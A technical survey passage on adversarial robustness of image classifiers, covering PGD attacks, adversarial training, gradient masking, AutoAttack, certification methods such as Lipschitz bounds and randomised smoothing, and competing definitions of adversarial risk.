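An attacker can compute gradients on an undefended network and use the resulting adversarial examples against a defended one, so hiding or flattening the defended network's gradients doesn't prevent this attack. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask anyone who proposes a defence to show that high-confidence examples from an undefended network fail to transfer to the defended one, and to attack the defended network directly with a strong method such as their L2 attack.

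## How can one tell whether a network is robust?

Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image they tried, which proves that those networks fail at the distances found. Proving that a network doesn't fail is much harder. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.5 from x, then ρ(x), the distance to the nearest change of answer, is at most 0.5. A proof that no input within distance 0.2 changes the answer, called a certificate, shows that ρ(x) is at least 0.2. If another attack searches within distance 0.4 and finds nothing, ρ(x) could still be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, because the search may have missed an adversarial example.

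Nobody can try every point in a ball, so researchers estimate robust accuracy on a test set by running strong attacks and counting the inputs the network still classifies correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that this count gives only an upper bound, since a stronger attack might succeed on more inputs. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs with both a correct answer and a certificate, is a lower bound. If the network still classifies 60 of 100 test images correctly under attack, and 35 of them have certificates, its true robust accuracy is between 35 and 60 per cent.

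For very small networks, a solver can compute the exact distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, so one can check how close attacks come to finding it. Marro and Lombardi (2023) did this in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* for small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best result from a pool of seven attacks overestimated the true distance by 2.04 to 4.65 per cent on average. This error is small, but the networks were far smaller than those in use, and a defence that interferes with gradients can make the error very large.

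### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack within a fixed radius is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put at the centre of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. The attacker starts from a random perturbation δ inside the ball and updates it many times by the rule

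δ ← proj( δ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x + δ, y)) ).

J is the loss, α is the step size, and "proj" moves δ back to the nearest point of the ball if the step has taken it outside. For L∞ distance, the projection clips each coordinate of δ to the range from −ε to ε. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, if a pixel value has already risen by 7 grey levels and the next step raises it by 2 more, the projection reduces the total rise from 9 levels to 8. Another operation keeps the pixel value between 0 and 1.

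Four steps are enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the ball, but attackers use 10, 50 or 100 because the gradient changes as the image moves. The extra steps allow a pixel that first went up to come back down. The attacker can also repeat the search from other random starting points and keep any result that fools the network.

Madry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starts and found that the final losses were very similar. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD. The evidence applies to the networks they tested and doesn't rule out a better search.

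### Adversarial training

Madry and colleagues also used PGD to train networks. They described the aim as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in the ball of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

To approximate the attacker's inner maximum, the defender runs PGD on each image in a training batch with the weights θ held fixed. The defender then works on the outer minimum by adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Each adjustment changes the network slightly, so the defender has to run the attack again for the next batch.

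With cross-entropy, a loss below log 2 means that the correct label has a probability above one half. If the defender could solve the inner problem exactly and found a maximum loss below log 2, that would certify that the network classifies every point in the ball around a training image correctly. PGD finds a high loss but perhaps not the highest, so training with it gives no such certificate.

How well the method works depends on the attack used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on examples from the fast gradient sign method. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, did the same on ImageNet and obtained robustness to single-step attacks. Some of their networks were more accurate on the altered images than on the originals. This effect, which they call label leaking, occurred because the attack uses the true label to compute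 the perturbation, and the networks had learned to read the label from the perturbation.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a more drastic failure. A large CIFAR-10 network trained with the fast gradient sign method at a radius of 12/255 classified 80.23 per cent of ordinary images correctly but none under a strong attack. The same kind of training at a radius of 2/255 gave a robust accuracy of 74.72 per cent.

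Multi-step training avoids much of this trouble but takes much more computation. With the usual ten steps, one training iteration takes about nine times as much as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

### Defences that hide their gradients

Defensive distillation had looked strong because it left attackers without usable gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found the same weakness in many later defences. They examined nine that researchers had presented at the ICLR 2018 conference with claims of white-box robustness but no proofs. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Madry's adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on hidden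 gradients.

Some defences put a step with no useful gradient in front of the network. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Pixels at 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so the gradient there is zero. But a pixel at 0.46 becomes 0.5, so a larger change to the pixel can still affect the network's answer. The attacker keeps the rounding when computing the network's answer and ignores it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is only approximate, but it usually points in a useful direction.

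Other defences choose a random resizing or a random set of neurons each time they run. The gradient from one run may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many runs. Defences that pass the image through a long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can use a change of variables to avoid differentiating through the chain.

Athalye and colleagues also described warning signs. A one-step attack should not beat an attack with many steps, and an attacker without access to the weights should not do better than one who has them. At a large enough radius, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so a defence that still classifies many images correctly at that radius has probably made the attack's search fail without becoming robust. Part of this checking is now automatic. *Auto-ART* (2026) presents a testing tool and reports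 that its check flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to hide their gradients, though with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 64 to 100 per cent.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies a defence and designs an attack specifically against it. This takes skill and time, and the people who propose a defence have little reason to try very hard to break it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose creators had attempted adaptive evaluations of their own.

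Croce and Hein (2020) offered a minimum standard in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest adversarial perturbation, and the fourth, Square, uses no gradients and only queries the network.

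One of the PGD versions replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of logits. In its untargeted form the attacker maximises

−(Z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first label is correct, the ratio is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. It becomes positive when the network makes a mistake. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the ratio at −0.5, so a defender cannot weaken the attack just by making the logits larger, which is how defensive distillation weakened other attacks.

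The main public record of AutoAttack results is a leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. Its organisers concede that adaptive attacks are valuable but argue that they take too long and cannot be standardised, so they restrict which models they accept instead. A model must have useful gradients in general, give the same answer each time, and run no optimisation while classifying. In late 2020, the CIFAR-10 table for L∞ radius 8/255 included four published defences with a robust accuracy of 1.35 per cent or less. One of them, Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, which appeared at ICLR that year, classified 93.79 per cent of ordinary images correctly and 0.26 per cent under attack.

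The choice of attack can change a result substantially, even when nobody is hiding gradients on purpose. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* gives one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy as 51.31 per cent under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43 per cent under AutoAttack. For the CIFAR-10 networks of Bartoldson and colleagues, 40 steps of PGD with a Carlini–Wagner loss gave results only about one point different from AutoAttack's. A PGD figure for one network is therefore not comparable with an AutoAttack figure for another.

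AutoAttack can miss many adversarial examples when a model lies outside the restrictions. In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network, computed on noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. They evaluated it with AutoAttack and reported results close to the best on the leaderboard. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) showed that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions hid the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques cut its robust accuracy from 62 to 4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 1 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

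Attacks are less well established for other kinds of change, such as altering a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares a new attack of this kind with the standard ensemble, AutoAttack's sparse counterpart. Across the CIFAR-10 tests, the new attack broke 455 cases that the ensemble missed and missed 263 that the ensemble broke. Either attack alone therefore overstated robustness, and running both would give a lower figure.

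### The best results against attacks

Progress on the RobustBench leaderboard has slowed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 robust models from the leaderboard in July 2026, and the most recent dated from 2024. The leading CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models in the paper's tables use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. All figures below are percentages, and the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack.

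| Dataset | Distance and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | MeanSparse | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | MeanSparse | 95.51 | 87.28 |
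| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | MeanSparse | 78.80 | 62.12 |

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, report a higher figure for ImageNet that is not on the leaderboard. They trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images, and it reached 71.0 per cent under AutoAttack at the same radius, measured on 5,000 images. To keep the computation manageable, they did most of the training on small images with a one-step attack, then trained briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack.

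Scaling up improves robustness only up to a point, at least on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images, then fitted curves that relate robustness to the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. The curves level off near 90 per cent accuracy on attacked images. The researchers estimate that humans reach about the same level, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer fit their original labels. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. The exact numbers are unreliable because they are extrapolated over many orders of magnitude, but they make it unlikely that more computing power alone will enable networks to match human accuracy.

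### Lipschitz certificates

The simplest kind of certificate limits how fast the network's logits can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function Z is the smallest number L for which

‖Z(x') − Z(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x' − x‖ for all x and x'.

If L2 distance is used for both inputs and logits, a Lipschitz constant of 3 means that moving the input by 0.1 moves the logits by at most 0.3. A global constant covers all pairs of inputs, while a local constant covers only pairs inside some region, such as the ball around one image, and may be much smaller.

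To get from this to a certificate, let a be the label that the network gives x and b any other label. The attacker has to close the gap Z_a − Z_b. Suppose the perturbation changes these two logits by s and t. The gap then changes by s − t, which is largest for a given length √(s² + t²) when the two logits move by equal amounts in opposite directions. In that case |s − t| is √2 times the length. A perturbation δ can therefore change the gap by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. Writing m for the difference between the largest and second-largest logits at x, the answer cannot change as long as √2 · L · ‖δ‖ is below m, so

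certified L2 radius = m / (√2 · L).

If the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and L = 1, the radius is 1/1.414, or about 0.71. If L = 5, the radius is about 0.14.

The formula is exact for a linear classifier with logits w·x/2 and −w·x/2. The gap is w·x and the Lipschitz constant is ‖w‖₂/√2, so the certified radius is |w·x|/‖w‖₂, which is the distance from x to the decision boundary. A local Lipschitz constant works the same way, but the certificate cannot extend beyond the ball where the constant holds.

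Finding a good value of L is difficult. A typical network alternates linear layers with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. ReLU has a constant of 1, and the constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound for the network, but often a very loose one. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 3 and another by 1/3, and the second layer does the opposite. For positive inputs, the two layers together return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. The product of their constants is 9, so the certified radius is a ninth of what the true constant would give.

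Designers therefore limit how much each layer can stretch vectors, usually to a Lipschitz constant of 1, and train the network to produce large gaps between class scores within that limit. Certificates for such networks take almost no computation. *LipShiFT* (2025) applies this approach to a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, but reports that the transformer still trails the best convolutional designs. Its AutoAttack tests use an L2 radius of 36/255. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about two-thirds of a grey level.

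### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave a certificate that requires no knowledge of the network's internals. The certificate applies to a new classifier built from the original network. To classify x, the new classifier makes many copies of x, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and returns the label that the original network gives most often.

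Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent label A on noisy copies of x, and p_B the probability of the runner-up B. Moving x by a distance r moves the centre of the noise by r, which can lower p_A. How far p_A falls depends on the region of the space that the old network labels A, and many different regions give the same initial p_A. It falls most if the region leaves out the points whose likelihood the move increases by the largest factor. For Gaussian noise, this factor depends only on a point's position along the direction of movement, so the worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction.

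Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The flat boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from x. After the move it is r/σ standard deviations closer, so label A keeps a probability of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ ).

By the same argument, label B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Label A stays ahead as long as the first number is larger than the second, which is true for every r below

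R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If the image moves by 0.3, label A still has a probability of at least 75 per cent and label B at most 25 per cent. If it moves by 0.64, both probabilities could be 50 per cent. With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 1.16.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from a sample. With 100,000 noisy copies and a permitted chance of error of one in a thousand, even a unanimous vote only shows that p_A is above 0.99993. The radius is then at most about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Such a certificate takes many runs of the network and can, rarely, be wrong. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. The method does, however, work for a network of any design. Cohen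 and colleagues used it to certify 49 per cent of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a dataset that had been too large for most earlier certificates.

### Solvers and bound propagation

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once we fix which of these every neuron does, the whole network is a linear function. A solver can therefore determine exactly whether the network is robust in the ball. It writes the network as a set of linear equations and inequalities with a yes-or-no choice for each neuron, then searches the ball for an input that gives another label a logit at least as large as the original label's. If it finds one, the network is either not robust there or exactly on the boundary. If it rules out every combination of choices, the result is a certificate of robustness. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built an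 early solver of this type, *Reluplex*.

Many neurons never switch within a small ball, so the solver can treat them as fixed. The difficulty comes from the others, because 50 neurons that may switch allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. A good solver rules out most of these in large groups, but the method is still slow for big networks.

Bound propagation is faster than exact methods but less precise. Its simplest form starts with the range of each pixel value in the ball and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the original label's logit is above the upper bound on every other logit, the answer cannot change. The ranges tend to widen at each layer because the method does not track how neurons depend on each other. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons both copy x, and the score is the first minus the second plus 0.5. The score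 is always 0.5, but the ranges allow the first neuron to be 0 while the second is 1. The method therefore computes a range of −0.5 to 1.5 and cannot certify the network, even though its answer never changes.

More refined methods replace the ranges with linear functions of the input, which preserves such relations. In this example the two copies of x cancel and the bound is exact. A ReLU that may switch still introduces an error. If its input z lies between −1 and 1, its output is never above the line (z + 1)/2, but at z = 0 that line gives 0.5 and the true output is 0. A verifier can reduce the error by splitting the problem in two, with z negative in one part and positive in the other, and calculating new bounds for each. Repeated splitting eventually gives an exact answer, so tools such as α,β-CROWN start with bounds that are quick to compute and split only where those are too loose to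 decide the question.

### The gap between proofs and attacks

Certified accuracy is well below accuracy measured under attack. In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2022), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues certified 40.06 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images at L∞ radius 8/255, using a network designed for certification. That is 35 percentage points below the 75.28 per cent MeanSparse achieved under attack. The gap is smaller for L2 certificates. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used randomised smoothing and removed the added noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean up noisy images, before classifying the result. They certified about 65 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, compared with 87.28 per cent for the best attack-based figure. On ImageNet, they certified 71 per cent at the same radius.

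These figures come from different networks, so the differences between them do not mean that attacks miss a third of the vulnerable images. Researchers choose a certifiable network because its bounds are tight, and this restricts what it can learn. The networks at the top of RobustBench are not restricted in this way, but the usual bounds on them are too loose to prove much, so their true robust accuracy could be close to the attack-based figure or well below it.

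An L2 certificate also covers a smaller range of L∞ changes than one might expect from its radius. If every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, the L2 distance is 1.74, so a certificate of 0.5 doesn't cover that change. It covers uniform changes of only up to 2.3 grey levels. In an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the same certificate covers uniform changes of up to about a third of a grey level.

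### How hard the problems are

Marro and Lombardi asked whether the problems themselves are inherently hard. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a radius ε of an input x is NP-complete. Solutions to problems in the class NP are easy to check once found. In this case, one run of the network shows whether the adversarial example changes the answer. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves all of its cases.

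The proof uses the fact that ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. If a and b are 0 for false and 1 for true, then "a and b" is ReLU(a + b − 1), and "not a" is 1 − a. Any logical formula can therefore be written as a network that outputs one label when the formula is true and another when it is false. If the ball contains every combination of true and false and the network labels its centre "false", an attacker who finds an adversarial example has found a combination that makes the formula true. Finding such a combination is a classic NP-complete problem. A full proof also has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.

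Proving that no adversarial example exists, the opposite problem, is coNP-complete. An adversarial example is itself a short proof that one exists, but there may be no short proof that none exists, since that is a claim about every point in the ball.

To train a robust network, the defender must find weights for which all changed inputs keep their label. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether such weights exist is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, even when the network has to be robust at only one input. Problems of this kind would probably remain hard even for someone who could solve every NP problem instantly. Without the theorem's restriction on which weights are allowed, the defender could set the last layer to zero and get a constant function, which is robust everywhere.

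Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps to explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. But all the results concern the worst case, and the networks in the proofs are built to encode logical formulas. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge this, and argue that problems in harder complexity classes tend to be harder in practice too. A simpler explanation is enough for many of the defences that failed. Their designers had tested them with attacks that could not follow the gradient, and better attacks found adversarial examples without solving any hard case of an NP-complete problem.

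The asymmetry also applies only to defences that act during training. As a proof of concept, Marro and Lombardi describe Counter-Attack, which runs an attack on every input it receives and flags the input if another label lies within distance ε. Suppose someone moves x to x', less than ε away, and the label changes. Since x is within ε of x' and has a different label, an exact attack on x' will find such a point, and the defence will flag x'. Evading the defence with a larger change is Σ₂ᵖ-hard in the worst case, while running it is only NP-hard. But running an exact attack on every input is too slow for large networks. With an ordinary attack instead, every flagged input is still within ε of a different label, but the defence will miss some inputs that it should flag.

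## What should the answer on the changed input be compared with?

Counter-Attack would raise some alarms even if it protected a perfect classifier, because such a classifier also changes its answer wherever the true label changes. Whether a change is a failure depends on what one compares the new answer with. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorted the definitions then in use by this comparison. One can compare h(x'), the answer on the changed input, with the classifier's earlier answer h(x), the original input's true label c(x), or the changed input's true label c(x').

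### Three definitions

Under the prediction-change definition, an attack succeeds if h(x') differs from h(x), which is the negation of the basic definition of robustness. Under the corrupted-instance definition, it succeeds if h(x') differs from c(x). The name comes from viewing x' as a damaged copy of x, from which the classifier should still recover the label of x. Under the error-region definition, it succeeds if h(x') differs from c(x'). The error region is the set of inputs that h misclassifies, and the attacker tries to move x into it.

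Each definition gives its own version of adversarial risk and of the average distance to an adversarial example. In the table, B(x, ε) is the ball of radius ε around x, ∃ means "there is", and Pr and E are the probability and average over inputs x drawn from the data distribution.

| Definition | Adversarial risk at radius ε | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | Pr[ ∃ x' in B(x, ε): h(x') ≠ h(x) ] | E[ inf{ r : ∃ x' in B(x, r): h(x') ≠ h(x) } ] |
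| Corrupted instance | Pr[ ∃ x' in B(x, ε): h(x') ≠ c(x) ] | E[ inf{ r : ∃ x' in B(x, r): h(x') ≠ c(x) } ] |
| Error region | Pr[ ∃ x' in B(x, ε): h(x') ≠ c(x') ] | E[ inf{ r : ∃ x' in B(x, r): h(x') ≠ c(x') } ] |

At radius zero, the attacker can't change the input, so the prediction-change risk is zero and the corrupted-instance and error-region risks both equal the ordinary error rate.

Corrupted-instance risk is the quantity that Zhao calls robust risk. It counts every input that h misclassifies from the start, and on all other inputs it agrees with prediction change. Therefore

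prediction-change risk ≤ corrupted-instance risk ≤ prediction-change risk + ordinary error rate.

For a classifier with an error rate of 5 per cent, the two risks differ by at most five percentage points. No such bound holds for error-region risk. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that either error-region risk or corrupted-instance risk can be zero while the other is positive.

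Gourdeau and her co-workers call corrupted-instance risk "constant-in-the-ball" risk, because h must give the one label c(x) throughout the ball. They call error-region risk "exact-in-the-ball" risk, because h must match c exactly at every point of the ball. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) confirms that each pair of names refers to the same definition, and describes constant-in-the-ball as the more widely used definition.

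Theorists can write down the same comparison in several ways. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, compare versions of corrupted-instance risk in which the attacker picks the worst point for each input, moves inputs by a fixed or random rule, or shifts the whole distribution of inputs by a limited distance. They work out conditions under which these versions agree. They also show that the most obvious formula sometimes fails to define a probability, because the set of inputs within ε of a region can be too irregular to measure. For inputs made of real numbers, this problem disappears if the regions where the classifier gives each label are Lebesgue measurable. These are technical repairs, whereas switching the comparison from c(x) to c(x') can change whether a classifier counts as robust or fragile.

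### A stricter definition

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, objected that the usual definitions penalise a classifier for changing its answer even when the true label has changed too. They reproduce altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures in which this has happened, some with 4.5 per cent of the pixels changed and others with a change of up to 6 in L2 distance. In their definition, a perturbation is adversarial only relative to a reference classifier, which for pictures is human vision. With c as the reference, x' must lie in the ball and satisfy three conditions:

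h(x) = c(x), c(x') = c(x), h(x') ≠ c(x).

Suggala and colleagues count a change to the input x as adversarial when the classifier h is right at x, the true label stays the same, and h's answer becomes wrong. If h is already wrong at x, they count that as an ordinary error and subtract it from the adversarial risk.

Diochnos and colleagues describe this stricter definition as a hybrid that requires h(x') to differ from both c(x) and c(x'). With two labels, this implies that the true label is unchanged, because c(x) and c(x') must both be the other label. With more labels, the definition can be met even when the true label changes. For example, if a picture of a cat turns into a picture of a dog and the classifier answers "ship", the answer differs from both true labels. Suggala and colleagues use only two labels, so this case can't arise in their work.

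Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, calls a perturbation relevant if it changes the true label and irrelevant if it doesn't. Liu's conditions for a true adversarial example are that the perturbation is small, that it is irrelevant and that the classifier h changes its answer. They don't require h to be right on the original input. With two labels, a perturbation that turned a wrong answer into the right one would therefore count as a true adversarial example. Suggala and colleagues' condition h(x) = c(x) excludes this case.

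### A classifier on a line

The definitions are easiest to tell apart when each input is a single number. Suppose the true label is "negative" below 0 and "positive" from 0 upwards, but h switches from "negative" to "positive" at 0.1. The error region is then from 0 up to 0.1. The table shows whether an attack can succeed at various inputs under each definition, where "strict" means Suggala and colleagues' definition.

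| h switches at | x | Radius | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 0 (the truth) | 0.05 | 0.2 | yes | yes | no | no |

The attacker can move the input from x = 0.15 to x = 0.07, where the true label is still "positive" but h outputs "negative". The changed input is uncontroversially an adversarial example.

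At x = −0.15 with radius 0.2, the attacker can raise the input to at most 0.05. The classifier h outputs "negative", the true label of x, everywhere in the ball, so x has no adversarial example under the prediction-change or corrupted-instance definition. But the true label is "positive" between 0 and 0.05, so h is wrong there. Inputs in that range are invariance-based adversarial examples, because the true label has changed while h's output has stayed the same.

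When x = 0.05 and the radius is 0.02, h is wrong at x and everywhere else in the ball, so the corrupted-instance and error-region attacks succeed without changing the prediction. Under the strict definition, this is an ordinary error.

In the last row h is perfect. The attacker can still move x = 0.05 below 0, where h correctly switches to "negative". Under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, this is a successful attack, although h has made no mistake.

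These cases affect the averages too. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the adversarial risks, in per cent, are:

| h switches at | Radius | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| 0 (the truth) | 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

For example, at radius 0.2 the inputs from which an attacker can reach the error region run from −0.2 to 0.3, a quarter of the whole range. Correcting the classifier reduces the error-region risk from 25 per cent to zero. It leaves the prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks unchanged, because it only moves the point where the answer changes.

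### When the definitions agree

All these definitions agree at an input x under two assumptions. The first, which Diochnos and colleagues call initial correctness, is that h is right on the original input, so h(x) = c(x). The second, which they call truth proximity, is that the true label is constant in the ball, so c(x') = c(x) for every x' in it. Then h(x), c(x) and c(x') are all the same label, so it doesn't matter which of them h(x') is compared with. Both assumptions hold at x = 0.15 in the example.

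If only initial correctness holds, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree, but the error-region definition may differ from them, as at x = −0.15. If only truth proximity holds, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree, but the prediction-change definition may differ from them, as at x = 0.05 with the small radius.

Researchers can ensure initial correctness by attacking only inputs that the classifier gets right, as Carlini and Wagner did on ImageNet. Truth proximity is a claim about the world, and for photographs it is plausible as long as the changes are too small to see. It becomes less plausible as the radius grows, and it also depends on where the inputs lie. Suggala and colleagues' margin condition states it for a whole distribution, requiring that a randomly drawn input have probability zero of lying within ε of a point with a different true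 label. If inputs are spread evenly along the line, this condition fails at every radius above zero, because some inputs always lie within that radius of 0. If no input fell between −0.5 and 0.5, it would hold at any radius below 0.5.

### Rules with many variables

Diochnos and colleagues studied how much the definitions can differ in a simple learning problem. The inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits flipped. The true function c and the classifier h are both monotone conjunctions, which output 1 if every variable on a list is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose c uses 2 variables, and h uses those 2 and 18 more.

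To change the answer of h from 0 to 1, an attacker must flip every 0 among its 20 variables. On average there are 10. If all 20 are already 1, a single flip changes the answer. The expected prediction-change distance is therefore

|h|/2 + 2^(−|h|),

where |h| is the number of variables in h. For 20 variables this is just over 10.

Reaching the error region takes far fewer flips. The classifier is wrong whenever the 2 true variables are both 1 and at least one of the 18 extra variables is 0. The attacker sets the 2 true variables to 1 and, in the rare case that the extra variables are all 1, flips one of them to 0. That takes at most 3 flips, and about 1 on average. Diochnos and colleagues prove in general that, unless h equals c, the expected number of flips needed to reach the error region is at least a sixteenth of the shorter rule's length and at most that length plus one.

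With a budget of 3 flips, the formulas give a prediction-change risk of 0.13 per cent, a corrupted-instance risk of 25 per cent and an error-region risk of 100 per cent. Nearly all of the 25 per cent is inputs that h gets wrong without any flips.

If the learner drops the 18 useless variables from h, leaving the true rule, the expected prediction-change distance falls from 10 to 1.25, because a rule with 2 variables is easy to switch on and off. The corrupted-instance distance is also 1.25. The error-region distance becomes infinite, since no input is misclassified. Dropping the variables therefore makes the classifier eight times less robust by the prediction-change measure but perfectly robust by the error-region measure.

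Accurate classifiers can show the same gap as an h that is wrong on a quarter of all inputs. Diochnos and colleagues ran a standard learning algorithm, Find-S, on strings of 100 bits. It starts with the conjunction of all 100 variables and deletes each variable that is 0 in a training example whose true output is 1. When the true function is a conjunction of 20 variables, only about one string in a million has the output 1, so a training set of 7,232 examples almost never contains one. Without one, Find-S returns its starting conjunction, which is wrong on fewer than one input in a million. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance distances are about 50 bit flips, and the error-region distance is about 10.

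The size of the gap depends on the learner. Diochnos and colleagues also tried a local search method that adds, removes and swaps variables. At their settings, it never uses more than 8 variables. Its rules have no more variables than the true rules, and when the true rule has 20 or more, the three distances are nearly equal.

The setting also makes the definitions more likely to disagree. With every string equally likely, a few flips can change the true label of many inputs, so truth proximity fails over much of the space. The experiment is good evidence that the definitions aren't interchangeable in general, but it gives little reason to expect a large gap between them for photographs at a radius of a few grey levels. Diochnos and colleagues say that their theorems don't cover distributions of images.

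### The case for prediction change

The prediction-change definition doesn't involve c, so it needs no labels. Anyone who has the classifier can test whether it meets the definition on unlabelled inputs, including those it receives in daily use, and a solver can prove that it does from the network's weights alone. The definition also fits cases where the user wants stable answers, for instance when a sensor adds noise and the answer should be the same as without it.

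If we compare the model's answer on the changed input with its answer on the original, a constant classifier counts as robust, a weakness that *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) also points out. The comparison also doesn't show which of two inputs is at fault. If x and x' are neighbours with different answers, then x' is an adversarial example for x, and x is equally one for x'. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises this puzzle but keeps the usual definition. In practice, we can distinguish the two because x came from the test set and x' from the attacker, but the comparison itself doesn't use that information. The error-region definition avoids the puzzle, because whether a point is misclassified doesn't depend on where the attacker started.

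### The case for corrupted instance

A corrupted-instance attack needs only the label of each original input, which any labelled test set supplies. The result combines accuracy and stability in one number, so a constant classifier no longer gets a perfect score. Gourdeau and her co-workers add that the definition still makes sense when no exact function c exists, for instance because the same input can appear in the data with different labels.

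The drawback is that it requires a constant answer in every ball, even if the true label changes within it. Pydi and Jog note that even the best possible classifier can have positive risk. With two classes, zero risk is possible only if the inputs of one class lie at least 2ε from those of the other. Otherwise their balls overlap, and a point in the overlap would need both labels.

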